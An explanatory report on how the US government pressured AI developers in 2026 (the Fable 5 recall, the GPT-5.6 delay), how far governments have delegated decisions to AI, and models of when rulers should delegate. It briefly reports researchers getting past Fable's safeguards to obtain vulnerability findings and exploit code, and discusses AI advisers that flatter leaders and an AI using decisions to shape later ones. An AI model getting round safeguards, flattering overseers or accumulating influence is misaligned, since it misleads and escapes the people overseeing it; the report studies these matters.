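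The Pentagon failed to gain control of Claude's limits and gave up using Claude, but it gained a way to put pressure on other suppliers. Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, the company's strongest model for cybersecurity.

### The June executive order

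Mythos also prompted the White House to reconsider its policy on new models. Trump planned to sign an order on early government access to them on 21 May but called it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

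The full text is in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), and the process has three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
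3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order also bars using this section to create any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. On paper, then, the order lets the state see a model only if the developer agrees, and gives it no right to delay a release.

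### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much stronger step under a different power. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It had released them on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes the order as the first US export control placed on an AI model rather than on hardware.

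Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying such a standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's original notice to the company gave no specific details. Much of the evidence remains classified or disputed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified a recall.

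It is also unclear who made the decision. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud division, which also sells access to Claude, had alerted senior officials. In the Cairo Review's view, intelligence agencies were probably involved too, and officials and companies improvised the process. The review suggests that cloud providers could become something like regulators, because they host the models and can see how people misuse them.

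Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

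The US government used a power over exports to withdraw Fable at home, and the product came back with tighter limits. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this early access did not prevent the withdrawal. Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical evidence.

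### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. On 26 June it announced that only a small group of partners would get the model at first. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described the limited release as a voluntary response to a government request and said such releases should not become the long-term default. They also report that OpenAI shared customers' names with officials, who gave feedback.

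Other reports make the arrangement sound less voluntary. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026), which put the initial group at 20 partners. Tom's Hardware reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked for the delay, and that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn against a public release without approval. OpenAI could have refused in theory, but that would have been hard because the government had just taken a competitor's best model offline.

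Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration cleared a full launch of GPT-5.6 on 7 July. OpenAI released the model two days later. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This suggests the government had some influence over the product as well as its release date, though it is not clear that officials demanded any particular change.

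Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the emerging system a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, made a similar criticism. A normal licensing law would tell companies what they had to prove and let them appeal. In June 2026 there were no published criteria and no appeal process, so officials could in principle favour one company over another without having to explain why.

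### What replaced the improvised rules

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test the hacking abilities of advanced American models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date testing would begin. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

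Companies now have a standing procedure instead of phone calls and emergency letters. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review may last, or what happens to a company that declines to take part. Without seeing those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework has ended the informal licensing of June or made it permanent.

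### Proposals in Congress

Some legislators have considered going much further. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as early contingency planning rather than imminent policy.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The bill would let the government forbid whole classes of model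 rather than take them over, and a government that enforced it would have no superintelligence of its own to merge with.

Some technology executives take the possibility of nationalization seriously. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that he had been warning industry leaders for six months that they would be nationalized (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Sacks opposed nationalization, arguing that it would speed up a fusion of companies and government that was already under way.

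### China's standing controls

China already has permanent versions of several controls that Washington improvised in 2026. Compulsory registration gives officials information about models and a chance to object, and procurement lets the state shape models for its own use. Officials can also influence which companies train large models by allocating scarce computing capacity, and they can guide a company's decisions through Party channels without issuing a formal order.

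Official policy fits The Cairo Review's prediction that Beijing will steer companies before it seizes any. A 2025 law on the private economy confirms that private firms remain an important part of the Chinese system. The official formula for military AI, "safe, reliable, controllable", gives the state the final say but does not require it to own leading laboratories.

This account describes the tools Beijing has, but gives much less information about how often Beijing uses them to stop or change a model. American interventions are easier to document because companies publish the orders they receive and challenge them in court. A Chinese company that gets a quiet instruction from an official may have good reasons not to publish or challenge it. The public record therefore probably understates Chinese control compared with American control.

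### How far the forecast has held up

The 2026 record supports the forecast of soft nationalization, even under the stricter test of whether officials can force a company to withhold, change or release a model. US officials made Anthropic withhold one model. They also got changes to Fable, and apparently to GPT-5.6, as part of clearing the models for release. But they have so far been much less successful at commandeering models than at stopping them, and could not make Anthropic provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

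The Cairo Review predicted that classified work would come last, but intelligence agencies were already using Claude in 2024, before the government had tried to control any model's release. The dispute with Anthropic grew out of that military work. Government control has also not increased steadily. Trump scrapped the compulsory reporting introduced in 2023. Companies are also influencing the government as it tries to control them, and the period of early access shrank from 90 days to 30 after technology leaders objected.

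The record offers little evidence of anything close to full nationalization. Talks about a government stake in OpenAI were still preliminary in July, and such a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. There is no public sign that officials choose what laboratories research or which models they train. The release restrictions concerned hacking ability and lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic complied with the government's order and OpenAI agreed to a delay, so neither case settled whether the government could keep a model off the market for months against a company's will.

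The Cairo Review argues that each use of these powers also makes openly available models more attractive, especially Chinese ones, because users see them as less exposed to sudden decisions in Washington. Foreign businesses that lost Fable overnight in June have a practical reason to keep such a model as a backup.

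## How much government work has been handed to AI?

By late 2026, governments used AI mainly to advise officials and to prepare work for their approval, which is Level 1 or 2 on the five-level scale. Two governments had announced far more. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised AI agents that would make and carry out decisions across half of its federal government, and Albania put an AI "minister" in charge of public procurement. Neither had published evidence that AI was making these decisions.

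| Case | What leaders announced | What was running by late 2026 | Level in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE federal services | Autonomous agents in 50% of sectors and services by 2028 | Four agents that mostly assist staff | 1–2 |
| UAE cabinet | An AI system as advisory member | An adviser made up of 32 AI assistants, approved in September | 1 |
| Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | An AI board member with a vote | One vote among several | Does not fit the scale |
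| Albania's Diella | An AI minister overseeing all public tenders | A chatbot that helps people use public services | 1 at most |
| US civilian agencies | Wider use of AI, including for drafting rules | Assistants, analysis and drafting | 1–2 |
| US military and intelligence | Commercial models for all lawful uses | Analysis and cyber operations, plus older weapons that fire automatically | Mostly 1–2, with 4 in some older weapons |

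The levels are estimates, because governments publish much more about what their systems can do than about how often officials overrule them.

### The UAE's plan for half its government

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that 50% of government sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", which would mean Level 3 or above. The government would assess ministers, directors general and agencies during those two years on how quickly they adopted the technology, which gives ministers a personal reason to automate even services that already work well.

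The cabinet soon ordered every ministry to form a project team headed by its minister. It also began a programme to train 80,000 federal employees and approved the first services for conversion. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* sorts these services into those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, but does not name any. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they include decisions about residence permits, for example, or only appointment booking.

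The government launched its first four agents in May and describes their roles modestly. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes a procurement agent that supports procurement teams, a tax agent that helps verify data and review returns, and a "customer happiness" agent that finds information for the staff who answer the public. The fourth agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults, so it may act alone in routine cases. The descriptions don't mention any agent awarding contracts or issuing tax demands.

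The state oil company, ADNOC, reported more use of AI than the ministries did. At the same event, it said that it ran over 115 agents in functions such as finance, procurement and auditing, and that employees were using 3,000 AI models built for their own jobs. These figures don't measure whether ADNOC's work has improved.

Most of the activity over the following months was preparation. In June the government announced 90-day sprints in which 50 federal bodies would develop agents, according to *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) in Middle East AI News, a newsletter that uses AI in its writing. In September a ministerial council reviewed the first phase, which covered training staff and listing, assessing and ranking government services and tasks. Al Bayan's *المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية يستعرض المرحلة الثانية من مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026)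 reported that the ministries' own AI services would launch only in the next phase. A city-level programme in Dubai, announced in October, was still assessing hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies (The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026)).

The UAE cabinet approved the launch of the shared technical platform, FedAI, only on 25 November. Federal agencies will use it to build and run AI agents, and can reach several AI models through a single secure gateway. Some are commercial models and others are open models running on state-controlled infrastructure, according to Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that the first 17 partner companies joined two days later. The platform could make the UAE less dependent on any one supplier, provided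 agencies have already tested a replacement model on their own work.

Mira, a general assistant for the public, will not be available until March 2027. *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), on the UAE government's official portal, describes such assistants as filling in information, completing "authorised" steps and following up on requests, with human support when needed.

### How the UAE could reach 50%

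Agencies could reach the target without handing over many decisions. Al Hammadi reports that a self-assessment will determine whether a system counts as agentic, so ministries that expect to be graded on adoption may influence which systems count.

The goal has also become vaguer. The strategy approved in November aims for models "supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. Tax inspections where an inspector reads an AI summary before each decision, which is Level 1, could count toward that half. The strategy also aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of their output by 90%. The announcement gives no baseline for either figure, so success will be hard to check.

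### AI in the cabinet and the boardroom

The UAE has also given AI an advisory role at the top of government. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 (The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025)). The system is also an advisory member of the boards of federal bodies and government companies, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*. An advisory member presumably has no vote.

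It is unclear how much the cabinet used this system in early 2026. On 2 September ministers approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Adviser System", which may be the same project under a new name. According to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, it has 32 specialised assistants that will analyse policies and laws, estimate their effects and make recommendations. They will also work with ministers around the clock to track whether decisions are carried out.

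This is Level 1, but ministers may find the advice hard to ignore, because rejecting a recommendation may mean explaining why to a prime minister who is assessing them on their use of AI.

Kazakhstan has formally gone further. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI would join its board as a voting member. SKAI doesn't fit the five levels well, because it has some formal authority but can't decide anything by itself. Its vote changes the outcome only when the human directors are closely divided. Its analysis could matter more than its vote if directors who haven't studied the board papers tend to follow it.

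### What UAE officials can still override

In December 2026 the UAE cabinet issued a decree-law on AI in federal bodies that is much more cautious than the April announcement. Federal bodies may use AI to perform their legal functions and make decisions, without amendments to each separate law. But this does not transfer their powers to the AI, which may only analyse and recommend in discretionary matters, according to Al Amir, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*.

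People affected by a decision with legal consequences must be told if AI played a substantive part in preparing it, and they keep their existing rights to object, appeal and request a review. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) describes the law as requiring human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures. Al Amir describes a looser requirement, with oversight proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy.

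The difference matters for routine work. Suppose a shopkeeper applies to renew a licence, and the rules require only a valid lease and a paid fee. If an official must review every renewal, the process stays at Level 2. If proportionate oversight can mean checking a sample, an agent could renew licences by itself at Level 3 or 4. Under either reading, an official would have to decide whether to waive a fine because the shopkeeper has been ill, since that involves discretion. The decree-law seems to rule out Level 5. The cabinet will issue more detailed regulations and can set special rules for particular agencies or sectors.

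How closely officials can oversee AI agents will depend partly on the number of cases. By Al Amir's figures, federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year. If agents handled half of these and officials spent one minute reviewing each, the work would take about 1,400 full-time staff. At ten minutes each, it would take about 14,000, equal to 18% of the 80,000 employees due for AI training. Many transactions are probably payments or simple requests that need no review, so the UAE could carefully check the important ones. It would first have to identify them correctly, and under the decree-law, the agencies that use the AI systems also classify the systems' risks.

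Huda Al Hashimi, a deputy minister of cabinet affairs, describes the division of labour as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The phrase comes from the part of the project that covers strategy, foresight and policy, where ministers could easily keep formal authority while losing effective authority to the AI that prepares their options.

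### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister who would oversee all public procurement, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

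The title does not seem to have given Diella any legal power. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that the presidential decree appointing Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella, so formal authority stayed with a human politician.

There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a tender. In February 2026 it was still a chatbot working within set limits, and Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, saw no public sign that it had begun making decisions on its own (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). By November, the new electronic procurement system Diella was supposed to work in did not yet exist. Rama said in a speech that the government was ready to start building it and was preparing Diella to help with technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. In its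 summary of the speech, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's Media and Information Agency promises that humans will still make the decisions.

If that promise holds, Diella will move to Level 2 at most. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year, apparently 2027 (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant for the procurement system, called Gjoni (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

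Rama's figures suggest that Albania made its main progress on tenders without Diella. The share of procedures in which officials negotiated directly with a firm, without competition, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. About 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union in 2025. These figures don't show that tenders are honest, because firms can agree beforehand on who will win. An AI system that only scored the bids could miss such an agreement too.

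Anti-corruption prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They charged the agency's director and deputy director and two technology company owners, but had not indicted any of them by August 2026. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. The headline on Pérez's article nevertheless describes the AI minister as caught up in the scheme.

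The case still weakens the argument for Diella, which Rama presented as immune to bribes and intimidation, because the people who set its rules and supply its data can be bribed or threatened. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but IntelliNews reports that the government has not fully explained how the system will oversee tenders.

Diella's appearance also led to a lawsuit. The actor Anila Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use her face and voice for one year in the e-Albania assistant. She says nobody told her that the figure would become a minister. She asked an administrative court to suspend its use and is seeking €1 million in damages. The government argues that her claim has no basis. The dispute is about consent and personal data, and does not affect Diella's authority over tenders.

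### The United States

Federal use of AI in the United States has been more piecemeal. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) finds that civilian agencies more than doubled the number of AI uses they disclosed between 2023 and 2024. Even so, private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that gap was growing. The number of uses is a poor measure of delegation, because a translation tool counts the same as a system that screens benefit claims.

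Forethought blames several old problems for the slow pace. Agencies lack technical staff, have trouble buying software and run outdated systems that do not share data well. Security and legal requirements add delay. Officials also take a personal risk when they try something new, and gain little if it works. In the UAE, by contrast, ministers risk a poor assessment if they adopt AI too slowly.

Forethought argues that slow adoption is also dangerous, because agencies that put it off may later rush to automate during a crisis, with less time for testing and less expertise of their own. This seems plausible, but the figures come from before April 2025, when AI agents were much weaker, and some agencies have since become bolder. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. If officials approve the text, this is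 Level 2. Federal agencies must usually also publish proposed rules for comment, so outsiders can catch mistakes that a hurried official missed.

The military is the heaviest user. The Defense Department accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, according to Forethought, although its share of federal IT spending has historically been less than half. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff.

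Defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude by then, and reportedly used it in the capture of Nicolás Maduro the following month. Public accounts do not establish what Claude contributed. It could have summarised documents for an analyst, or produced plans that commanders had little time to question. Both uses would formally be Level 1 or 2, but the second would give the AI far more effective authority.

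Some weapons reached Level 4 long before today's chatbots. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and fire at an incoming missile without human approval, because people would react too late. Its job is narrow, and sailors can switch it off. A general-purpose model in an autonomous weapon, one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow, would make a much wider range of decisions.

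### Measured results

The best-known government trials of generative AI tested Level 1 assistants. In late 2024 the UK government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade did not find good evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive. Both findings could be right, because people can write emails faster without their department settling more cases. People may also overestimate how much time a new tool saves them.

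Neither trial tested whether AI makes good decisions. A useful test would give the same files to officials and to an AI system, then compare their errors, their treatment of different groups and how many of their decisions were upheld on appeal. The UAE's announcements about its first four agents contain no such comparison. If the government begins delegating decisions in the next phase without making this comparison, it won't know whether the services it has converted treat people better, even if it can count them.

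### Autocracies and democracies

In these cases, autocracies and democracies have so far delegated similar amounts of work to AI. The UAE's agents and the American tools mostly assist officials. Albania, which holds competitive elections, gave an AI system a more dramatic title than any monarchy has. None of these governments has given AI final legal authority.

Autocracies may find it easier to move up the scale quickly. The UAE's leaders could set one target for the whole federal government, tie ministers' assessments to it and authorise the use of AI everywhere with a single decree-law. An American president would have to deal with Congress's control of spending, separate agency statutes and lawsuits. But elected leaders can still make rash promises, as Albania's did by announcing an AI minister before there was a working system.

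The clearest difference is that outsiders can check official claims about Diella more easily than those about the UAE's agents. Journalists, prosecutors and a private lawsuit have made it fairly clear that Diella remains a chatbot and that its builders are under investigation. Almost everything known about the UAE's agents comes from government announcements, state media or newspapers repeating them, so the UAE may have delegated less or more than it says.

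Six cases are too few to support a general rule, and most are known because leaders wanted publicity. An autocracy that let AI choose whom the police watch might not announce it, and a democracy's intelligence service might not either.

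## Would rulers knowingly hand their decisions to AI?

Governments routinely delegate decisions to people who know more than ministers or can act faster. A drug regulator understands clinical trials better than a health minister, and a ship's captain can return fire before a cabinet could meet. Delegation also helps politicians avoid blame. Several times between 1988 and 2005, the US Congress let an independent commission choose which military bases to close, and kept only the power to reject the whole list. Members could tell angry voters that they had not picked the local base.

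Governments sometimes give up control of a decision because nobody would believe their promises otherwise. Central bank independence is the best-known example, and probably the closest precedent for a ruler knowingly giving an important power to AI.

### Central banks

A government that sets interest rates may be tempted to cut them before an election. Firms and unions that expect this will raise prices and wage demands in advance, which causes inflation even if the cut never comes. Promises not to do this don't help much, because the temptation returns at every election. Such promises are more credible when officials who don't face voters set the rate.

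The British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates in 1997, but it kept a good deal of control. The Treasury still sets the inflation target. In extreme economic circumstances it can also give the Bank orders on monetary policy, which lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them and after three months in any case. Parliament could repeal the arrangement with an ordinary vote. The European Central Bank is harder to overrule, because its independence rests on a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change.

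Rulers can also informally take back a decision they have delegated. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut its main rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021 while inflation was rising, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

Rulers will knowingly give up even an important decision, at least when the task is narrow and they can take the decision back. This is delegation rather than a handover, because a finance ministry that took control of interest rates back from its central bank could still hire economists to set them.

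### A model of when to delegate

The drawback of delegating a decision is that whoever receives it may want something different. The textbook chapter *Delegation* calls this "bureaucratic drift" when the decision goes to a government agency. Economists and political scientists weigh this drawback against the benefit of expertise, using a family of models that goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s and 1980s.

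Suppose a minister must order vaccine doses for the winter. The number the country will need is θ. Everyone knows its expected value, but the true figure varies around that value with a standard deviation of σ. If the minister orders x doses, the harm is the squared error, (x − θ)², so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones. A minister who decides alone can do no better than order the expected number, which gives an expected harm of σ². An expert knows θ but always orders b doses too many, so the harm is b². The minister should delegate if

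b² < σ².

With σ at 10 million doses and b at 4 million, the minister's loss is 100 from deciding alone and 16 from delegating. The minister should therefore let the expert decide, despite knowing that the expert will order too much.

The minister could instead ask the expert for a figure and then decide. But an expert who wants a bigger order will exaggerate, the minister will discount the figure, and some of the information will be lost. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that rulers do better by delegating than by asking, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to their uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto is usually worse for the ruler than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. This weakens the case for having AI propose decisions and officials approve them, although the result assumes that the expert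 adjusts proposals to get them past the veto.

Squaring the error makes the arithmetic easy but is not essential. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, show that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on the ruler's dislike of risk. If harm simply grows in proportion to the error, and the need for vaccines follows a normal distribution, the expected harm is about 8 from deciding alone and 4 from delegating. Bendor and Meirowitz argue that a less noticed assumption matters more, that uncertainty is the same for every policy. A minister who repeats last year's order may have a fairly good idea of what will happen, and so need an expert less.

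### When the ruler does not know the bias

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that the classic models assume the ruler knows the expert's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. When b is uncertain, the expected harm from delegating is the average of b²:

E[b²] = (average bias)² + (standard deviation of the bias)².

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) includes the same average of the squared bias in its model of when people delegate to AI.

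Suppose an AI system's bias still averages 4 million doses, but with a standard deviation of 12 million. The expected harm is 16 + 144 = 160, which is worse than the 100 from deciding alone, so the minister refuses to delegate. Nearly all of the harm comes from not knowing what the system will do, and removing the average bias would only reduce it to 144. The minister would do better with a human expert who reliably orders 9 million doses too many, because the harm would then be 81.

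Now suppose auditors learn to predict the system's behaviour better, which cuts the standard deviation to 5 million but leaves the average bias at 4 million. The expected harm falls to 16 + 25 = 41, and the minister delegates. (The minister would do so at any standard deviation below about 9.2 million.) Better verification can therefore matter more to a ruler than better average behaviour. Verification also protects against misplaced trust. Without it, a minister who assumes that the system shares the government's aims, apart from a small known bias, will calculate an expected harm of 16 when the true figure is 160.

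The same arithmetic can give a ruler reason to accept a system that nobody has verified. If a war or rapid technological change made the future harder to predict and raised σ to 13 million, the loss from deciding alone would rise to 169. The minister should then accept the system that was too risky before, even though it is no more trustworthy.

Limits on the decision can reduce this danger. Laussel and Long (2019) study how voters should constrain a politician whose aims they don't fully know, and find that the best arrangement is a floor and a cap, with a free choice in between. The more uncertain the state of the world, the wider that range should be. In the vaccine case, parliament might let the AI system order any number between 40 and 70 million, which would limit the damage even a badly biased system could do.

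Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a rational ruler would let an AI system make every decision only if its aims were almost perfectly aligned with the ruler's. A system with quite different aims can still be worth using for particular tasks if it is accurate enough or has access to better options. A government could therefore sensibly let such a system order vaccines without being ready to let it make every decision.

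### What the model leaves out

The model covers one decision with limited harm. An AI system that made many decisions could use some of them to influence later ones, for example by choosing which officials keep their jobs. If the ruler could never take the power back, they would lose every later chance to correct a bad order. A capable system might also face choices that no minister would have faced. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of high-stakes automated negotiations.

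Rulers also care about more than good policy. Many people seek office because they want to decide things, and a president may prefer making a mediocre decision to watching a machine make a better one. This reason not to delegate doesn't weaken as AI improves.

Dessein's model leaves out the possibility that an adviser would tell the truth, and this is its most important omission for AI. Asking for advice works badly in the model because experts exaggerate to get their way. If a ruler could ask an AI system what to do and get an honest answer, much of the case for delegating would disappear.

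### Shulman's truthful advisers

Carl Shulman described such advisers at length in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagines AI systems that forecast the results of policies better than human experts do, and that leaders have good reason to believe.

His main example is Covid. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to avoid blame. An AI adviser that read hospital reports and news articles could have warned China's top leaders how badly an uncontrolled outbreak might hurt the country and the party. Local officials could have followed its advice without much fear, because they could have cited it as evidence that they acted sensibly. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other laboratories' tests while its own was faulty. An AI adviser could have told the president this, shown which delays were holding up a vaccine, and estimated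 how much each would hurt the president at the next election.

All of this depends on whether leaders can check that the advice is honest, which Shulman calls potentially an "absolutely critical linchpin". He expects the leaders of a country like the United States or China to have systems that their own allies built or at least audited, so they wouldn't have to take the developer's word for it. Rival parties could each train a model to predict events accurately, then examine its internal workings to find out which claims it represents as true. If the rivals' results matched, even a politician with no technical knowledge would have a reason to believe them. Shulman compares this to scientists of different religions agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived.

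This would lower the uncertainty about bias that made the minister refuse. But it assumes that leaders want the truth. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person it advises feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what that person would like to believe. A listener who doesn't notice the tilt mistakes flattery for evidence. Even one who notices it and corrects for the predictable part learns less, because the advice responds less to the facts.

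Shulman notes that people often choose news that supports their own side, and that a regime which tunes its AI to strengthen loyalty could end up deluding its own leaders. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's grasp of the facts. But a president who surrounds himself with flatterers today could probably also find an AI that flatters him.

### What a ruler gains by giving up the decision

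A minister with a truthful and well-informed adviser can order exactly the number of doses the country needs, which reduces the expected harm to zero. A perfectly aligned AI system would do no better if it placed the order itself, so the minister can gain only speed, capacity or commitment by handing over the decision.

A government might let AI make decisions because officials would respond too late, as with a missile approaching a ship, or because there are too many cases for them to read, as with the hundreds of millions of digital transactions that UAE federal bodies complete in a year. Some governments have refused to accept speed as a reason in the case of nuclear weapons. Neither reason requires a government to give up control, because it can still write the rules, check samples and take back any decision that goes badly.

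Commitment is the only one of the three gains that gives a well-advised ruler a reason to make the decision hard to take back. Suppose a government promises foreign investors that it will never raise taxes on their factories, and puts an AI system in charge of the tax rate. If the finance minister can retrain the system, the investors have no more reason to believe the promise than before. To make it binding, the government would have to give up its ability to change the system, perhaps by law or by giving someone else control of it. Even then, most governments would probably prefer an arrangement like a central bank, with an emergency clause.

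This argument is stronger for formal authority than for effective authority, which can pass to a system that proposes the options, as *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes. Ministers will also stop departing from a system's advice if they have regretted every past departure, even if the advice has always been completely honest. They would have knowingly given up their influence one decision at a time, without ever agreeing to transfer power.

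### Democrats and autocrats

Elected leaders have reason to want good advice, since results affect their re-election and advice from a trusted source helps them defend unpopular choices. Formally handing a decision to AI is riskier, because opponents can accuse them of surrendering the country to a machine. But leaders who expect to lose power may want to bind their successors, which is one reason politicians have accepted independent agencies.

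The forum post *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* proposes that AI both advise and monitor leaders. Monitoring systems would flag misconduct, and sensitive actions could require approval from both a human and an AI. Leaders would probably welcome the advice more than the monitoring, so voters or courts would have to insist on the monitoring.

Autocrats have more to fear from the people who work for them than from voters. Generals can stage coups, ministers can build their own followings, and officials at every level have reasons to hide bad news. A commenter on the same post argues that policymakers probably stay accountable because they need thousands of bureaucrats to carry out their orders and supply most of their information. That accountability gives autocrats a reason to replace bureaucrats with AI.

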